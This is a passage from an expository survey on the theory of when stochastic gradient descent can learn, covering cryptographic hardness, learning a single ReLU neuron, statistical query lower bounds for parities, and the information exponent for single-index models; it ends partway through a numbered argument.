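Recent evidence on the security of local pseudorandom generators is mixed. The leading candidate, due to Oded Goldreich, applies a fixed rule to small groups of seed bits. Some cryptographers had conjectured that it is secure whenever the groups overlap little enough, a property called expansion. Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch*, refuted this for a widely studied rule, using a code that an OpenAI model discovered. They constructed groups that overlap very little but produce outputs that a polynomial-time test can tell apart from random bits. The attack depends on this choice of groups, and Daniely and Vardi need only one secure generator with polynomial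 stretch. Hair and Sahai still conjecture that randomly chosen groups are secure, and they base a new encryption scheme on that conjecture. Tan and Vasudevan (2025), in *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions*, support the random version by proving that, for any rule, if recovering the seed is hard, then the outputs of a shorter version look random.

Learning parity with noise (LPN) appears in the table only indirectly, through its links to local generators, but it matters more when labels are noisy. The secret is a string of d bits, and each label is the parity of the input bits that the secret selects, flipped with a fixed probability below 1/2. Solving about d linear equations reveals the secret if no labels are flipped, but with flips, the classic 2003 algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman is only slightly faster than exponential. *Verifiable quantum advantage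 in extremely low depth* (2026) mentions that combining this algorithm with a known reduction also gives a subexponential algorithm when an adversary chooses the flips. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Most other breaks that AI found in 2026 were of particular cryptographic constructions and did not solve the underlying problems. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes eight such cases. Even a polynomial-time algorithm for LWE would not affect the general argument, which requires only that some one-way function exists. It would, however, invalidate the hardness proof on Gaussian inputs for networks with two hidden layers, and for networks with one hidden layer and slight noise.

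### Real tasks are not ciphers

The hard targets in these proofs come from cryptography, and predicting a cipher is very different from recognising a cat in a photograph, so it is fair to object that the theorems have little to do with practice. They do not imply that SGD will fail on photographs, and a method could fail on almost every cipher key yet work on every dataset that anyone cares about. The theorems also describe what happens as d grows, so they set no limit for a network of any fixed size.

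Servedio allows arbitrary input distributions because a designer may know little about the conditions in which a learner will have to work. Dropping the requirement that a guarantee cover every distribution is reasonable, but it does not produce a guarantee. A proof that SGD learns from photographs has to use a property that photographs have and ciphers lack. The hardness theorems only rule out candidates for this property. For example, it is not enough that a network of polynomial size fits the labels exactly. If that network has two or more hidden layers, also assuming Gaussian inputs is still not enough.

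A guarantee for Gaussian inputs therefore has to restrict the target as well. According to Li and colleagues, the known polynomial-time algorithms for one hidden layer all make assumptions about the weights, for instance that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. In 2022, Chen and colleagues listed networks with non-negative output weights as an open case, which Zheng's 2026 algorithm covers. Another option is to keep the network small. For ReLU networks of any depth without bias terms, an algorithm from 2020 takes time polynomial in d if the number of neurons and the target accuracy are fixed, though the time can grow very quickly with both.

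## What an assumption on the inputs buys: learning one neuron from clean labels

Suppose SGD trains a single neuron σ(w·x) on clean labels y = σ(v·x), where v is an unknown unit vector. The hardness results do not apply, because efficient algorithms for this problem have existed since 2009. SGD on squared loss can still fail if the activation is a ReLU, and how it fails indicates what an assumption on the inputs has to rule out.

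### Inputs on which a ReLU neuron never learns

Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, proved that no guarantee for the ReLU can cover every input distribution, even inside the unit ball. Let F(w) = ½ E (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))², which is half the expected squared loss and has a minimum of 0. For any random start that draws the d weights independently, there are inputs of length 1 and a target v for which F never falls below 1/(8d), with probability at least 1 − exp(−d/4). This holds for gradient descent, for SGD and for gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. (The inequality used in the proof actually gives exp(−d/8), which is still only about four in a million for d = 100.)

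The construction uses d equally likely inputs. Input i is zero except in coordinate i, where it is 1 or −1, matching the sign that the starting weight wᵢ is less likely to have. The target weight vᵢ has the same sign as that coordinate and size 1/√d, so every label equals 1/√d.

If wᵢ starts with the wrong sign, the weighted sum on input i is negative, so the ReLU is inactive and SGD changes nothing when it draws this input. All other inputs are zero in coordinate i, so they cannot change wᵢ either, and it stays at its starting value. For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both labels are 0.71. If the weights start at (0.3, −0.2), training moves the first to 0.71 and leaves the second at −0.2.

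Each weight has the wrong sign with probability at least 1/2, so when d is large, at least a quarter of them almost certainly do. Each wrong weight adds 1/(2d²) to F, for a total of at least 1/(8d). Always predicting 0 gives F = 1/(2d), so at least a quarter of this trivial loss remains however long training runs. If the starting weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, as they usually are, any choice of signs works, so a single fixed dataset causes this failure for every such distribution. Replacing each input with a small cloud of nearby points does not prevent the failure.

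A linear predictor would fit these data, because v·x equals the label on every input. The ReLU neuron fails because it trains on only some of the examples. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves more generally that once the set of active examples stops changing, gradient descent on a ReLU neuron is the same as gradient descent for a linear model on the active examples alone.

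### The slope in the gradient

The squared-loss gradient on one example is the residual times the slope σ′(w·x) times x, and the slope causes the failure. The GLM-tron algorithm leaves the slope out and moves w by the average of (y − σ(w·x))x, so it still corrects an inactive neuron whose output is too low. *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression* (Kakade, Kanade and colleagues, 2011) proves that this works for all inputs in the unit ball and any non-decreasing activation that has slope at most 1 and is known to the learner. With m examples, the excess loss is of order 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor.

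Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Learning High-Dimensional Single ReLU Neuron*, compared SGD with GLM-tron on inputs that again have one non-zero coordinate each, but this coordinate is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If the signs of the target weights are random, SGD's expected loss is at least half the loss from always predicting 0, however many examples it uses. GLM-tron's loss can be made as small as desired. So making x and −x equally likely isn't enough to guarantee that SGD learns the neuron.

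Another remedy is to keep the gradient and change the activation. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, such as 0.1, so its slope is never zero. For activations whose slope stays between two positive constants, Yehudai and Shamir proved that gradient descent converges to v from every start, provided the inputs vary in every direction. The inputs on which the ReLU fails meet this condition. Frei and colleagues showed that gradient descent reaches a low loss with any strictly increasing activation if the inputs are bounded, although w may not approach v.

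### Spread: why the gradient points towards v

For the ReLU itself, Yehudai and Shamir added a condition on the inputs. Project the inputs onto the plane that contains w and v. For every w, the projected inputs must have a density of at least β at all points within distance α of the origin. The activation must be non-decreasing, with a slope of at least γ between 0 and 2α, so the ReLU qualifies with γ = 1. (Activations that go up and down raise separate difficulties, even on Gaussian inputs.)

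Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition with values of α and β that do not depend on d. The inputs in the counterexample violate it because they project to a handful of isolated points. Real data can violate it too, for example when one pixel is black in every image, because the inputs then have no density in any plane containing that pixel's direction. Mixing in a small share of Gaussian inputs would restore the condition, but with a small β.

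The main theorem says that if w has length at most 2 and its angle to v is at most π − δ, then

∇F(w)·(w − v) ≥ (α⁴βγ² / 8√2) sin³(δ/4) ‖w − v‖².

When the left side is positive, a small enough step against the gradient brings w closer to v. The proof for the ReLU has four steps.

1. The left side is the average of (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) σ′(w·x) (w·x − v·x) over the inputs. Since σ never decreases, the two differences never have opposite signs, and no input makes a negative contribution.
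2. Leaving out inputs can therefore only lower the average. Keep those with w·x > 0 and v·x > 0 whose projection lies within α of the origin. On these inputs the ReLU changes nothing, so each contributes (w·x − v·x)².
3. In the plane, the remaining points fill a slice of a disc of radius α. Its opening angle is 180° minus the angle between w and v, which is at least δ.
4. The density on the slice is at least β. The average is therefore at least β times the integral of (w·x − v·x)² over the slice, and elementary geometry gives the rest of the bound.

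At an angle of 180°, the slice is empty, so every input that activates the trained neuron has label 0. Training can therefore only shrink the neuron's output.

### Light tails: from a good direction to convergence

A good direction leads to convergence only if w stays where the theorem applies. If w starts at a distance of less than 1 from v, its angle to v is below 90° and its length is below 2. Each step reduces the distance, so both bounds continue to hold, and with exact gradients the distance shrinks exponentially. Small random starting weights are within this distance of v with probability close to 1/2, since they are about as likely to point towards v as away from it.

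SGD needs a further assumption because a step based on one example can point the wrong way, and an input with a very large norm could move w out of the good region. Yehudai and Shamir therefore assumed bounded inputs. With a small enough step size η, the errors largely cancel over a block of about 1/η steps, and the distance shrinks by a constant factor in each block with high probability. Strict boundedness is convenient but not necessary, since tails as light as a Gaussian's are enough for SGD and a finite fourth moment is enough for gradient descent.

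The resulting SGD bound is polynomial but extremely loose. For inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere of radius √10 in ten dimensions, the theorem's formulas require more than 10³⁰ steps to reduce the squared distance between w and v from 0.9 to 0.01 with 99% probability. Frei and colleagues later proved that with clean labels, online SGD reaches loss ε after on the order of 1/ε examples.

### Rotational symmetry: almost every start works

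Inputs are rotationally symmetric if their distribution looks the same from every direction, as with a standard Gaussian. For such inputs, Yehudai and Shamir proved that under gradient flow the angle between w and v never grows and w cannot shrink to zero. Gradient flow therefore converges to v from every non-zero start of length at most 2, unless the start points exactly away from v. In high dimensions, a random start succeeds with probability exponentially close to 1.

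For standard Gaussian inputs the gradient has an explicit formula,

∇F(w) = w/2 − (1/2π) [ sin θ · w/‖w‖ + (π − θ) v ],

where θ is the angle between w and v in radians. Take v = (1, 0) and start at w = (−0.5, 0.5), so that θ is 135°. The bracket is (−0.5, 0.5) + (0.785, 0), and the gradient is (−0.295, 0.170). The table shows what happens if each step subtracts the whole gradient.

| Step | w | Angle to v | Length of w | Squared distance to v |
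|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.50, 0.50) | 135° | 0.71 | 2.50 |
| 1 | (−0.20, 0.33) | 122° | 0.39 | 1.56 |
| 2 | (−0.01, 0.28) | 92° | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| 3 | (0.23, 0.30) | 52° | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 4 | (0.55, 0.25) | 25° | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 5 | (0.77, 0.15) | 11° | 0.78 | 0.08 |

The weights first shrink while they turn, and then grow towards v. After ten steps they are within 0.01 of it. At the start, ∇F(w)·(w − v) is 0.53. The general theorem guarantees only about 0.0006 even with the best choice of α, so its bound has the right sign but is more than 900 times smaller than the actual value. If the weights start at (−0.5, 0), exactly opposite to v, the gradient is w/2, and they shrink to zero without turning.

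The angle argument fails without symmetry. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent on Gaussian inputs with mean (0, 1) instead of zero, again with v = (1, 0). From several starting points the angle grew at first, and it seemed to take every value up to 180°. Training still reached v each time, but a proof for this case could not rely on keeping the angle small.

Symmetry also simplifies the loss. *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* (Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig, 2023) shows that, for general rotationally symmetric inputs, the loss depends only on the correlation w·v if w and v both have length 1. A random start in d dimensions has a correlation of about 1/√d. For a known non-decreasing activation, the paper's results imply that online SGD can raise the correlation to 1/2 with a number of examples proportional to d.

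### Independent coordinates: nearly Gaussian projections

Few real datasets are rotationally symmetric. Independence of the coordinates can partly replace symmetry, because a weighted sum of many independent numbers is close to Gaussian as long as a few weights don't dominate. Bruna and colleagues show that the true gradient, measured along v, differs from its Gaussian counterpart by at most a constant times ‖w‖₄² + ‖v‖₄², where ‖w‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the weights. For a vector of length 1, ‖w‖₄² is 0.01 with 10,000 equal weights but 1 with a single non-zero weight. The bound is of little use in the second case, where the weighted sum can be far from Gaussian. For example, if the coordinates are ±1 and v has a single non-zero weight, v·x is also ±1.

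No one has yet proved a complete guarantee of this kind from independence alone. Bruna and colleagues outline an argument for a randomly chosen v, but it relies on their conjecture that SGD rarely visits weight vectors dominated by a few coordinates. They also require a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU.

### A neuron with a bias

In practice most neurons also have a bias, a trainable number b added to the weighted sum, so they compute σ(w·x + b). The bias is equivalent to the weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1. That coordinate has no spread, so the theorems above do not cover neurons with a bias.

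Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, found that adding a bias b creates more bad stationary points. If the inputs have length at most c and b is below −c‖w‖, the neuron is inactive on every input and the gradient is zero. These points fill a cone, whereas without a bias the only bad stationary point under the spread condition is the origin.

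Training can start inside this cone. Suppose the inputs are uniform in a ball of radius r, and all weights and the bias start uniformly between −1 and 1. The probability that gradient descent never moves is then greater than 1/2 − r√d, which is 0.4 for d = 100 and r = 0.01. Starting the bias at zero, a common default, avoids this problem but not every failure. If the target's bias is so negative that the target is active only on a thin cap of the ball, gradient flow still misses the global minimum with probability close to 1/2. Missing it hardly matters for uniform inputs, since nearly all labels are zero, but it can matter a great deal if half the inputs lie in the cap.

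Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small enough steps converges exponentially fast to the target if the starting loss is below F(0), the loss when all weights and the bias are zero. Every bad stationary point has loss exactly F(0), and the loss never rises during training, so gradient descent cannot reach one. The theorem does not require symmetry, but it does require bounded inputs and anti-concentration, meaning that no thin slab of space contains much of the probability.

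Small random weights usually meet this condition. Expanding the square gives

F(w) = F(0) + ½ E σ(w·x)² − E σ(w·x)σ(v·x),

where w and v now include the biases. Halving w halves the last term but divides the middle one by four. For short enough w the last term is therefore larger, provided that some inputs activate both neurons. In the Gaussian example without a bias, any start at 135° shorter than about 0.097 has a loss below F(0). In high dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly within 135° of v. So if the bias starts at zero, the target's bias is not too negative and the inputs satisfy the spread condition, gradient descent succeeds with probability close to 1.

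The same argument works for a neuron without a bias. It raises Yehudai and Shamir's success probability from about 1/2 to nearly 1 without assuming rotational symmetry, which they had left as an open problem. The convergence rate is again very pessimistic. For inputs of length √d, the constants in the theorem make the number of steps grow like d²². The proof uses exact gradients of the expected loss rather than SGD, which Vardi and colleagues left to future work.

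### Weaker assumptions with a different gradient

The spread condition excludes all discrete inputs, including vectors of bits. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023) removed this condition in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, and their guarantee also tolerates corrupted labels. They call a lower bound on the density "anti-anti-concentration" to distinguish it from anti-concentration, which limits how much probability can gather in one place.

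The inputs must still meet two conditions. First, those on which the best neuron's weighted sum is clearly positive must vary in every direction. Second, the probability that an input extends further than r in any given direction must fall at least as fast as r⁻⁵, which allows much heavier tails than a Gaussian's. Vectors of independent ±1 bits satisfy both conditions. If the tails fall exponentially, the number of examples the algorithm needs is nearly proportional to d and only polylogarithmic in 1/ε.

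The algorithm runs mini-batch SGD on a convex substitute for the squared loss. The substitute's gradient on one example is (σ(w·x) − y)x, the same correction that GLM-tron uses, without the factor σ′(w·x) that appears in the gradient of the squared loss. The theorem therefore does not show that SGD on the squared loss itself would succeed on such inputs.

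## What a squared-loss gradient reveals about the target: correlational queries

The guarantees for one neuron depend on a gradient that points towards the target. For some other targets, the gradient is nearly the same whichever of them produced the labels, so following it leads nowhere. Expanding the square shows how this can happen. For a network f(x; w), the gradient of the expected loss R(w) = E (f(x; w) − y)² is

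∇R(w) = 2 E [f(x; w) ∇f(x; w)] − 2 E [y ∇f(x; w)].

The first term contains no labels, so anyone who knows the input distribution can compute it in advance. The labels enter only through the second term, which holds, for each weight, the average of y times some function of x. Two targets with the same averages produce the same gradient, even if they differ in other ways.

The formula for a ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs has this form. Its w/2 term does not depend on the labels and only shrinks the weights, so everything the neuron learns about the direction v comes from the bracket.

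Other losses can extract more from a label. The absolute error |f − y|, for example, has the gradient sign(f − y)∇f, which is not proportional to y. But if labels are only ever 1 or −1, this makes no difference, because any function ψ of input and label can be rewritten as

ψ(x, y) = ½[ψ(x, 1) + ψ(x, −1)] + ½y[ψ(x, 1) − ψ(x, −1)].

The first part again contains no label, and the second is y times a function of x. So when labels take two values and the input distribution is known, correlations with the label give all the information that any average can. Bshouty and Feldman proved this equivalence in 2002. It fails if the learner doesn't know the input distribution, and it can also fail if labels take more than two values.

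### Queries with a tolerance

SGD estimates the average from a limited number of examples. Michael Kearns's statistical query model, published in full in 1998, describes learning from such estimates. The learner chooses a function ψ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives a number within τ of its average, where τ is the tolerance. The learner never receives individual examples. A correlational query is a statistical query of the form ψ(x, y) = yφ(x).

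Kearns introduced the model to find algorithms that tolerate noisy labels. If each ±1 label flips independently with probability 0.1, every correlation with the label shrinks to 0.8 times its original value. An algorithm that needs only correlations still works if it divides the noisy answers by 0.8, though those answers must meet a slightly smaller tolerance because the division also magnifies their errors.

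The average of n independent values between −1 and 1 has a standard error of at most 1/√n, so 10,000 examples are enough to answer a query to within about 0.01. Theorists therefore often treat a gradient computed from n examples as a set of queries with tolerance 1/√n. One gradient step on a network with p weights then counts as p queries.

A lower bound on queries suggests how many examples SGD needs, but does not prove it. In the query model an adversary may choose any error up to τ, whereas sampling errors are random, as Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) point out in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent on a training loss also involves terms that are not correlational, as Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*.

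### Why each query excludes few targets

Suppose a class contains M possible targets with values ±1, and any two different targets f and g are uncorrelated, meaning that the average of f(x)g(x) is 0. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) gives a short proof that correlational queries cannot find the right target quickly.

1. Take any query function φ with values between −1 and 1. The targets behave like M perpendicular directions of length 1, so the squares of φ's correlations with them add up to at most E φ(x)², which is at most 1.
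2. At most 1/τ² targets can therefore have a correlation of τ or more with φ. For all the others, 0 is a valid answer to the query.
3. Suppose the learner receives the answer 0 every time. Choosing queries in the light of earlier answers does not help, because the earlier answers are all the same. After q queries, the answers have excluded at most q/τ² targets.
4. The learner now returns a predictor h. Clipping h to the range from −1 to 1 cannot increase its loss, and h then counts as one more function φ. For every target that correlates with it by less than τ, the squared loss is E h² − 2E[yh] + 1, which is more than 1 − 2τ.

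Always predicting 0 gives a loss of 1. So unless q is at least Mτ² − 1, the learner does hardly better than this on some target. If the targets are slightly correlated, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz replace 1/M with the largest average squared correlation that any bounded φ has with the class, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Under the heuristic, gradient training for T steps with p weights and b fresh examples per step makes pT queries of tolerance 1/√b. The bound then requires pTb, the number of weights times the total number of examples, to be at least about M, the number of possible targets.

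### Parities: easy to identify, hard to find by correlation

Parities are the standard example of an uncorrelated class. Each input consists of d independent bits, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner must identify which k. The product of two different parities is the parity of the bits that occur in only one of them, so its average is 0.

This leaves no partial credit. If the label is x₁x₂x₃, the guess x₁x₂x₄ has zero correlation with it, and so does x₇x₈x₉. A learner that guesses sets of bits and checks their correlation with the label gets no signal until all k are right. (This depends on the bits being balanced, since with biased bits each relevant bit is correlated with the label on its own.)

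For fixed k, the number of parities grows in proportion to d^k. With d = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong candidates, so 50 examples identify the right one with 98% probability. But by the rule above, a network with 100,000 weights would need about 170 million examples.

The difficulty comes from using averages. Noise-free parity examples are linear equations, and when d = 100, Gaussian elimination solves them with slightly more than 100 examples and about a million operations. It uses individual examples and requires every label to be correct.

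The advantage over queries largely disappears with a constant share of random flips. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* states the usual conjecture that no algorithm detects a noisy parity of k bits in time d^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. The 2025 paper treats this conjecture as evidence that its own algorithm is close to optimal.

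The number of queries needed for learning also limits how narrow a network can be. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) converts query bounds into bounds on a measure of a network's width at the start of training. When this measure falls below its bound, different parities can all produce gradients indistinguishable from zero. A small network may therefore be able to represent a parity that only a much wider one can learn from noisy gradients.

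### SGD does learn sparse parities

In experiments, ordinary training finds small parities with roughly as much computation as the query bound suggests. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of small network, including two-layer ReLU networks, on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits among 10, 20 or 30 input bits. They used batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples, three types of random initialization and three losses, including squared loss. For every combination, with at least one of four step sizes, at least 5 of 25 runs reached zero errors on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps.

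The largest of these problems has 27,405 candidate sets, few enough to check one by one. The number of steps grew like a power of d, with an exponent that increased with k, but the growth became steeper for larger d. The experiments therefore don't establish that ordinary SGD needs only d^O(k) steps on large problems.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. Over a million runs on one problem, none succeeded unusually early, as some would if SGD were searching at random. Instead, the gradient contains a weak signal from the start, which Barak and colleagues explain with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1.

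The label term of its gradient for weight i is the average of y·xᵢ over all inputs, with those whose sum is not positive counted as zero. If bit i is relevant, multiplying the label by xᵢ removes that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. The condition that the sum is positive correlates more strongly with the shorter parity. For d = 101 and k = 4, the averages are about −0.0004 for relevant bits and 0.00001 for irrelevant ones. Sampling error falls to 0.0004 after about 3 million examples, so identifying the relevant bits reliably takes several times as many.

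In general, the gap is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about d^(k−1) examples. With small batches, each step is mostly noise, but the relevant weights slowly move away from the rest before the loss improves. For a simplified network that multiplies k linear functions, Barak and colleagues proved that gradient flow spends almost all of the time with an error of at least 49%. Their proof for two-layer ReLU networks needs batches of about d^k examples and a special random start, and it uses the hinge loss, a standard classification loss, instead of squared loss.

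That proof uses about d^(k+1) examples in total. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) reduced this to d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. For fixed k, their network has a constant number of neurons and therefore about d weights. The number of weights times the number of examples is then about d^k, which matches the lower bound.

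The training algorithm is sign SGD, which replaces each entry of the gradient by its sign and sets small entries to zero. The activation is z^k and the loss is 1 − y·f(x; w), whose gradient is just the label term −y∇f. On average, this gradient is exactly zero for every irrelevant weight. For a relevant weight, it is proportional to the product of the neuron's other k − 1 relevant weights. Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every step, which drives the irrelevant ones toward zero. In half of the neurons, the starting weights have signs that make the gradient exactly offset the decay of the relevant weights. All weights in the other half shrink toward zero, and the surviving neurons together compute the parity.

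Kou and colleagues tested this on 8, 16 and 20 bits for k = 2, 3 and 4, and reached average accuracies of 99.7%, 97.8% and 96.9%. These problems are even smaller than those of Barak and colleagues. Choosing the activation also requires knowing k, and taking signs works only because the relevant features are single coordinates of the input. So the result shows that a gradient method can reach the query bound, but not that plain SGD on squared loss does.

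### What a precise gradient gives away

The lower bound assumes that sampling error hides everything smaller than 1/√b. But a mini-batch gradient is the exact average over b particular examples, apart from rounding. With b = 1, it can reveal the whole example. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) uses this to prove that, on a suitable network, SGD with one example per step can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. It can therefore learn parities of any number of bits in polynomial time.

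The simulation by Abbe and colleagues works by recovering a single example from averages. It allows larger batches if the rounding error is below 1/(8b).

1. Let a query return the share of the batch that has some property. This share is a multiple of 1/b, so if the rounding error is small enough, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact count.
2. Count how many examples have a 1 as their first bit, and choose 1 or 0 with probability in proportion to the counts. Then take a new batch and do the same for the next bit, using only examples that match the bits chosen so far.
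3. When just one example in a batch matches, the counts reveal all its remaining bits. The result is a genuine random draw from the distribution, and obtaining it takes a number of batches proportional to d on average.

The squared-loss gradient can provide these counts even though it is correlational. Suppose labels are 0 or 1 and part of the network outputs 1 − w·Φ(x), where Φ lists the properties to count and w starts at zero. The output is then 1 for every input, so the residual is 0 on examples with label 1 and 1 on examples with label 0. With a suitable step size, one step sets w to the batch average of Φ(x), with label-1 examples contributing zero, so w now stores the answers for label 0. Other parts of the network do the same for label 1, choose the next query and run the imitated algorithm on the recovered examples.

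Standard 32-bit arithmetic has about 24 bits of precision. If the gradients are that accurate, batches of fewer than about 2 million examples meet the condition. Full-batch gradient descent can do the same if the rounding error is below 1/(8m) for m training examples, which requires 17 bits when m = 10,000.

Coarse gradients remove this ability. Abbe and colleagues proved that if the batch size b times the square of the rounding error exceeds a constant times log(pT/δ), any learner based on SGD can be replaced by one that makes pT statistical queries with a tolerance of one eighth of the rounding error, adding at most δ to the error. With ten bits of precision, the imitation works for batches below 128, while the reduction to queries needs batches of more than a million examples times the constant and the logarithm. Nobody knows what SGD can do between these limits.

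### Ordinary networks

At the precision and batch sizes of much ordinary training, the query bound does not follow for SGD in general. The networks of Abbe and colleagues are counterexamples to the unrestricted claim that SGD needs d^k steps to learn parities, but they are built to run another algorithm, unlike networks used in practice. Abbe and colleagues cite a result by Malach and colleagues that even requiring the network's initial output to be close to zero can significantly change what gradient training can learn.

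Abbe and Sandon also proved a limit that holds for every architecture and every start, provided that random noise of size σ is added to the gradients. The probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at least

½ − (J/σ)(1/b + C)^(1/4).

Here C is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn targets. For parities of k bits, C is one divided by the number of such parities. J is the total length of the gradients, weighted by step size, when the same network trains on random labels. The bound is uninformative for small batches. Even if J/σ were 1, it would guarantee an error of 49% only for batches of at least 100 million examples.

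The bound is for a randomly drawn parity, but symmetry extends it to each particular one. If the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, reordering the input bits changes nothing on average, so every parity of k bits is equally hard for the network. This argument covers the usual random initializations but not the constructions that encode a program.

When k is at least 2, online SGD is expected to take about d^(k−1) steps on fully connected networks of bounded width and depth with a rotationally symmetric random start. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes this as still a conjecture, proved only under specific assumptions such as noisy gradient descent on the expected loss. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) analyzes SGD directly, rather than through the query model, for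 targets that depend on a few directions of the input.

As with the cryptographic results, we can infer little about a typical task from the hardness of parities. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that gradient descent may still learn most other targets in the class efficiently. A target is hard for correlational queries when it has no noticeable correlation with any simple function of the input. A parity of ten bits is uncorrelated with every function of nine bits or fewer, whereas the output of a single ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs is correlated with a linear function.

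## Gaussian inputs and one hidden direction: the information exponent

Many targets fall between these two cases. They are uncorrelated with every linear function of the input but correlate with a quadratic or cubic one. When the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on a single direction, the lowest degree at which correlation appears largely determines how many examples online SGD needs.

In a single-index model, the labels are

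y = f(v·x) + noise,

where x is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions, v is an unknown vector of length 1, and f is a function of one variable, the link function. A single neuron is one example, but f may also rise and fall along v. Statisticians have studied these models for decades, and theorists now use them to test whether a network can find a relevant feature by itself. According to Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, a number of examples proportional to d is generally enough to determine v if computing time doesn't matter. A learner could try a fine grid of directions and keep the one that fits best. The grid grows exponentially with d, so the open issue is how many examples an efficient method needs.

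### The first non-zero Hermite term

The Hermite polynomials are the natural building blocks for functions of a Gaussian variable. The first four are

He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

If z is a standard Gaussian, any two different Hermite polynomials in z are uncorrelated, and He_k(z) has mean square k!. Every link function f with a finite mean square can be written as a sum of terms (c_k/k!) He_k(z), where c_k is the average of f(z)He_k(z).

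The information exponent p is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which c_k is not zero. The constant term does not count because it contains no information about v. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced the name in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020), but Dudeja and Hsu had used the same quantity in 2018.

For the ReLU, c₁ is the average of z·max{z, 0}, which is 1/2, so p = 1. The function z² is even, so c₁ = 0, and since z² = He₂(z) + 1, it has p = 2. He₃ has p = 3 by construction. The cube z³ equals He₃(z) + 3z and has p = 1, so subtracting 3z from it raises the exponent from 1 to 3. For z²exp(−z²), the quadratic coefficient is also zero, and p = 4.

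The exponent also indicates which simple average of the data reveals v. The average of yx is c₁v, so when p = 1 a learner can estimate v by multiplying each input by its label and averaging. For z² this average is zero, but the average of the matrix y(xxᵀ − I) is c₂vvᵀ, whose main eigenvector is v. For He₃ both averages are zero, and the first informative average is an array with d³ entries, or a billion when d = 1,000.

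### A loss that depends on one number

Suppose the learner knows f and trains the predictor f(w·x) on squared loss, rescaling w to length 1 after every step. Let m = w·v be the alignment between the weights and the hidden direction. The expected loss then depends only on m:

R(w) = 2 Σ (c_k²/k!)(1 − mᵏ) + noise variance.

To see where the powers of m come from, write z for v·x. Then w·x = mz + √(1 − m²)g, where g is another standard Gaussian, independent of z. Averaging He₃(w·x) over g gives

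m³z³ + 3m(1 − m²)z − 3mz = m³(z³ − 3z).

So the part of He₃(w·x) that depends on z is m³He₃(z). Likewise, the factor at degree k is mᵏ, and products of Hermite polynomials of different degrees average to zero.

When m is small, the term of degree p dominates the sum, and the slope of the loss with respect to m is proportional to m^(p−1). This slope is constant for p = 1, but for larger p it is zero at m = 0, so every weight vector perpendicular to v is a stationary point. In high dimensions, a random start is very close to one of these points. Its alignment m is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.032 for d = 1,000. With He₃ the loss (leaving out noise) is 12(1 − m³), which is only 0.003% lower at m = 0.032 than at m = 0.

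Many papers in this area replace squared loss with the correlation loss, 1 − y f(w·x). If w has length 1, the average of f(w·x)² is the same for every w, so the two losses have the same average gradient up to a factor of 2. Without that constraint the gradients can differ, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, point out that the two losses nearly agree if the output weight is small, because the residual is then close to −y.

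### Why most examples go into the search

Online SGD estimates the gradient of this loss from one example at a time, and each estimate is mostly noise. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) gives a short argument for how long SGD takes to escape the flat region, leaving out constants that depend on f.

1. A step of size η raises m by about ηm^(p−1) on average. This is the signal.
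2. The gradient on one example points along x, up to the rescaling, and has a length of about √d. Nearly all of it is perpendicular to v, so it lengthens w to about 1 + η²d/2. Rescaling w to length 1 then reduces m by about η²dm/2.
3. The gain exceeds the loss only if η is below 2m^(p−2)/d. The best choice is half of that, which leaves a net gain of m^(2p−3)/(2d) per example.
4. Doubling m therefore takes on the order of d/m^(2(p−2)) examples.

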